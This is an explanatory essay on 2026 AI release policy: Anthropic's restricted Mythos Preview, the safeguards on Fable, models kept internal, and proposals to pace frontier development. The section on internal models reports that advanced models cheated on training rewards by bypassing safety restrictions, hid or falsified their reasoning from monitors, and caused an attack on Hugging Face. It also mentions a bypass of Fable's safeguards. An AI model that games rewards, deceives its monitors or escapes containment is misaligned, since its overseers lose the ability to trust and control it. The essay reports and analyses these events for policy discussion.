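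Cost offers less protection than it once did. In 2022 Cottier estimated that running BLOOM for a day would produce 150 million words for $240, while the same output would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But the user would also have needed a very good computer science graduate and up to three months of preparation. In 2026 anyone could buy access to Kimi K3.1 Pro without that work. AISI paid about $85 to run one long simulated attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the same run would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that was less capable but rarely refused.

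## Release to selected users and models kept internal, 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as writing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a report without also selling the model, and it announced no plans for a commercial release.

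Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview resembled OpenAI's about GPT-2 seven years earlier, but Anthropic had much better evidence of danger. OpenAI had worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software.

### Who got access, and for what

Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Participants were to use the model for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own code. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

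*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, calls this selective release a "differential access program", meant to give defenders a dangerous ability before attackers have it. GPT-3's waitlist had no such purpose, because early access did little to help anyone defend against spam or propaganda.

Anthropic gave participants up to $100 million in credits, after which they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Split evenly among 50 organisations, the credits would be worth $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens. They cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it only had to supply the computing. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It probably gave up more in revenue from everyone else who would have bought the model. But the high price suggests that the model was expensive to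 run, and Anthropic may not have had enough processors to serve the general public in April.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 participants were at most 0.1% of them. A small group can still protect many people if it maintains widely used software, but a hospital that has to install the repairs itself benefits less.

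Anthropic said the main difficulty by then was checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and it planned to shift its support towards that work.

### Whether the model was dangerous enough to restrict

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and its public launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished between two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised.

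Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into a single score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was similar. Others had relied on tests that both models could nearly complete, which made it impossible to measure the gap between them. On a harder test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated attack on a whole network, the April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and no other model succeeded.

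The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun spending much more on the search, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the maintainers' leader saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

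Epoch AI's findings support the restriction, though they weaken part of Anthropic's case for it. A model that is much better at writing exploits helps attackers more than its predecessors did. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and they could have done much of that with models already on sale. The exploits did help defenders confirm that suspected flaws were real, which saved them from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that if access had been wide, companies would probably have had to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

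### From Mythos Preview to Fable

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position. Testers had been attacking the safeguards for several weeks before the release, so Anthropic was presumably close to finishing them when it made the 2 June statement. Three days after the launch, the government issued an order against the model, prompted by a way around those safeguards. The order gave outsiders some reason to doubt that the safeguards were robust enough.

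Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that it shares a base model with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 drops some of them, including those on cybersecurity, for a small group of partners. If someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, about potentially dangerous biology or chemistry, or for help distilling the model, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic is supposed to tell the user when this happens, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

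AI Dungeon had also switched to a substitute model when text set off a filter, but its substitute let players write what OpenAI had blocked. Anthropic uses its substitute to limit the help users can get with dangerous requests while still answering harmless questions that set off the filter by mistake.

Such mistakes are common whenever dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one security question in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged questions that really come from attackers is

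$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4.7\%$$

so about 19 of every 20 people it stops are innocent. These rates are invented, but the problem is real for security professionals, who ask the same questions as attackers every day. No classifier can separate the two groups if their words are identical. Anthropic therefore also needs to know who is asking, which is the purpose of the second set of access rules.

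Anthropic updated both models in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, again sharing one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the regular application procedures in place by then. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Verified security teams can also get advanced hacking abilities on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so Anthropic is vetting customers more than it is restricting a single model.

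Ordinary users working outside the restricted subjects seem to lose little from the safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

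The models behind the safeguards have become much better at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. In November, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic doesn't count among its Mythos models, scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed. The tasks may have changed between the two results, but the size of the gap suggests that Anthropic now sells, behind filters, a more dangerous model than the one it refused to sell in April. Whether the public is safer than it would have been with a release in April depends on how well the filters work and how many flaws defenders have repaired since.

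### The rules of 2020 and 2026 compared

| Point of comparison | GPT-3 in 2020 | Fable and Mythos in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Spam, disinformation and abuse | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Evidence at the time | No successful misuse found | Thousands of unknown flaws found by the model |
| Ordinary customers | Had to apply and wait | Can use Fable without applying |
| What the company vets | Each developer, then each application | Organisations that want fewer safeguards |
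| What it restricts | Certain kinds of application, especially open-ended ones | Certain subjects, in any application |
| Response to a forbidden use | Refuse approval or end access | Block the request or pass it to a weaker model |
| Time to a version without a waitlist | 17 months | 63 days |
| Weights | Kept private, with a licence for Microsoft | Kept private |

The largest change is that Anthropic lets anyone send Fable any request and has software judge each one as it arrives, whereas OpenAI judged applications in advance. OpenAI's filters were not reliable enough for this approach in 2020, but the company began moving toward it when it dropped production review in 2022.

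Companies used to vet users before giving them any access, but now vet those who want an exemption from the filters. This holds back fewer innocent people, since someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't have to apply. But if a filter fails, everyone immediately gains the ability it was blocking, whereas a spammer in 2020 first had to get past the waitlist.

Release to selected users retains some weaknesses of API-only access. Project December ran on a borrowed login, and a vetted organisation with thousands of employees has many logins that could be shared or stolen. Anthropic tries to detect this kind of abuse by monitoring Mythos customers' data, which it keeps for 30 days by default. The stored data includes sensitive material, such as descriptions of unrepaired flaws, and could leak as AI Dungeon players' data did in 2021. Anthropic plans to address this by running the monitoring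 on data that stays in the customer's own systems.

OpenAI also has versions of its models for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's review mentions GPT-5.5-cyber and the Daybreak programme, which increased funding for finding flaws. Anthropic's November comparison of models included GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on CyScenarioBench. Both companies now release strong models in stages and build separate versions for security work. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, so that launch is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's limited launch of Mythos Preview.

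### Models that stay inside the companies

Vetting customers does not help with models that are kept internal. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

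The sources gave two main reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at cheating to get the reward, including by bypassing safety restrictions. Second, developers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

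Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep future frontier models internal and give the public only products built with them, for example in science or mathematics.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and "many employees" could be a small share of two large companies. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied the account. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

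Anthropic is right about that. Release controls govern what outsiders can ask a model to do, but they don't prevent a model from causing harm while its own developer is using it. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July, and no customer had asked for it. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites the incident as a reason to consider risks that do not start with malicious people. Staff may also give an internal model more freedom than any customer would get, including access to the company's code and computers.

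Thieves can steal the weights of an internal model as easily as those of a released one. A company may also use an internal model to build its successor. If the model cheats on this work without anyone noticing, the resulting faults could carry over into later models, including those the company releases. Beth Barnes's 2023 warning about use by a company's own staff is much more pressing now that models do a good deal of the research.

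A developer that keeps a model secret can't learn from public use, the way OpenAI did with GPT-3, and outsiders can't report the model's faults. A company with sole use of the strongest model would also gain a great deal of power over everyone else. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and the same kind of advantage could be very profitable in business or finance. OpenAI writes that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy.

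Keeping a model internal is weak evidence of restraint, because the developer still benefits from the model and rivals can't distil one they can't query. A company with no interest in safety might do the same if internal use were valuable enough. Limits on the company's own use of the model would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic has taken a step of that kind. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The wait is much shorter than the six months before GPT-4's launch, but that delay applied only to the public.

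### A delay in training

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the statement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Mills about delays to pretraining.

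Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it, while OpenAI used up a little over a third of its lead before launching GPT-4. Anthropic might recover some of the time later, and outsiders can't check when it had originally planned to start. Still, the delay is a clearer signal than OpenAI's wait in 2022, because Anthropic announced it while it was happening and gave reasons that had little to do with finishing a product. It also comes before the model exists, so it postpones the risks of theft and internal misuse as well as those of release.

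### Proposals for shared limits

A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed that companies slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still opposed a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

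On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles, as quoted by Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grew.

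Downes, who writes about education and technology, considered this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if somebody independent decides when a limit may rise, because a company would have to stop until it had convinced them. If each company judges its own safeguards, Downes has a point, and the scheme would work much like OpenAI's existing safety framework.

The companies would also need a common way to measure how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives each actual next token $y_t$ a probability $p(y_t)$, its average loss over $n$ tokens and its perplexity are

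$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so under a shared limit, no company would go below a set level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Pachocki started the process by publishing OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. After OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, publishing the figures was a small but real sacrifice.

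On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

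The second drawback is that a company could avoid the limit by adjusting its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. This admission makes the third objection more believable because it is embarrassing for Anthropic.

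Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure and add three more: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure. Cheating had already kept METR from getting a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during a test. Loss is at least a single number that a company can calculate the same way for every model, although outsiders would need access to the unfinished model to check it.

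In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects that no agreement among American companies would be enough. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. Amodei estimates that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace and published their weights, a shared American limit would keep an ability from the public for about that long.
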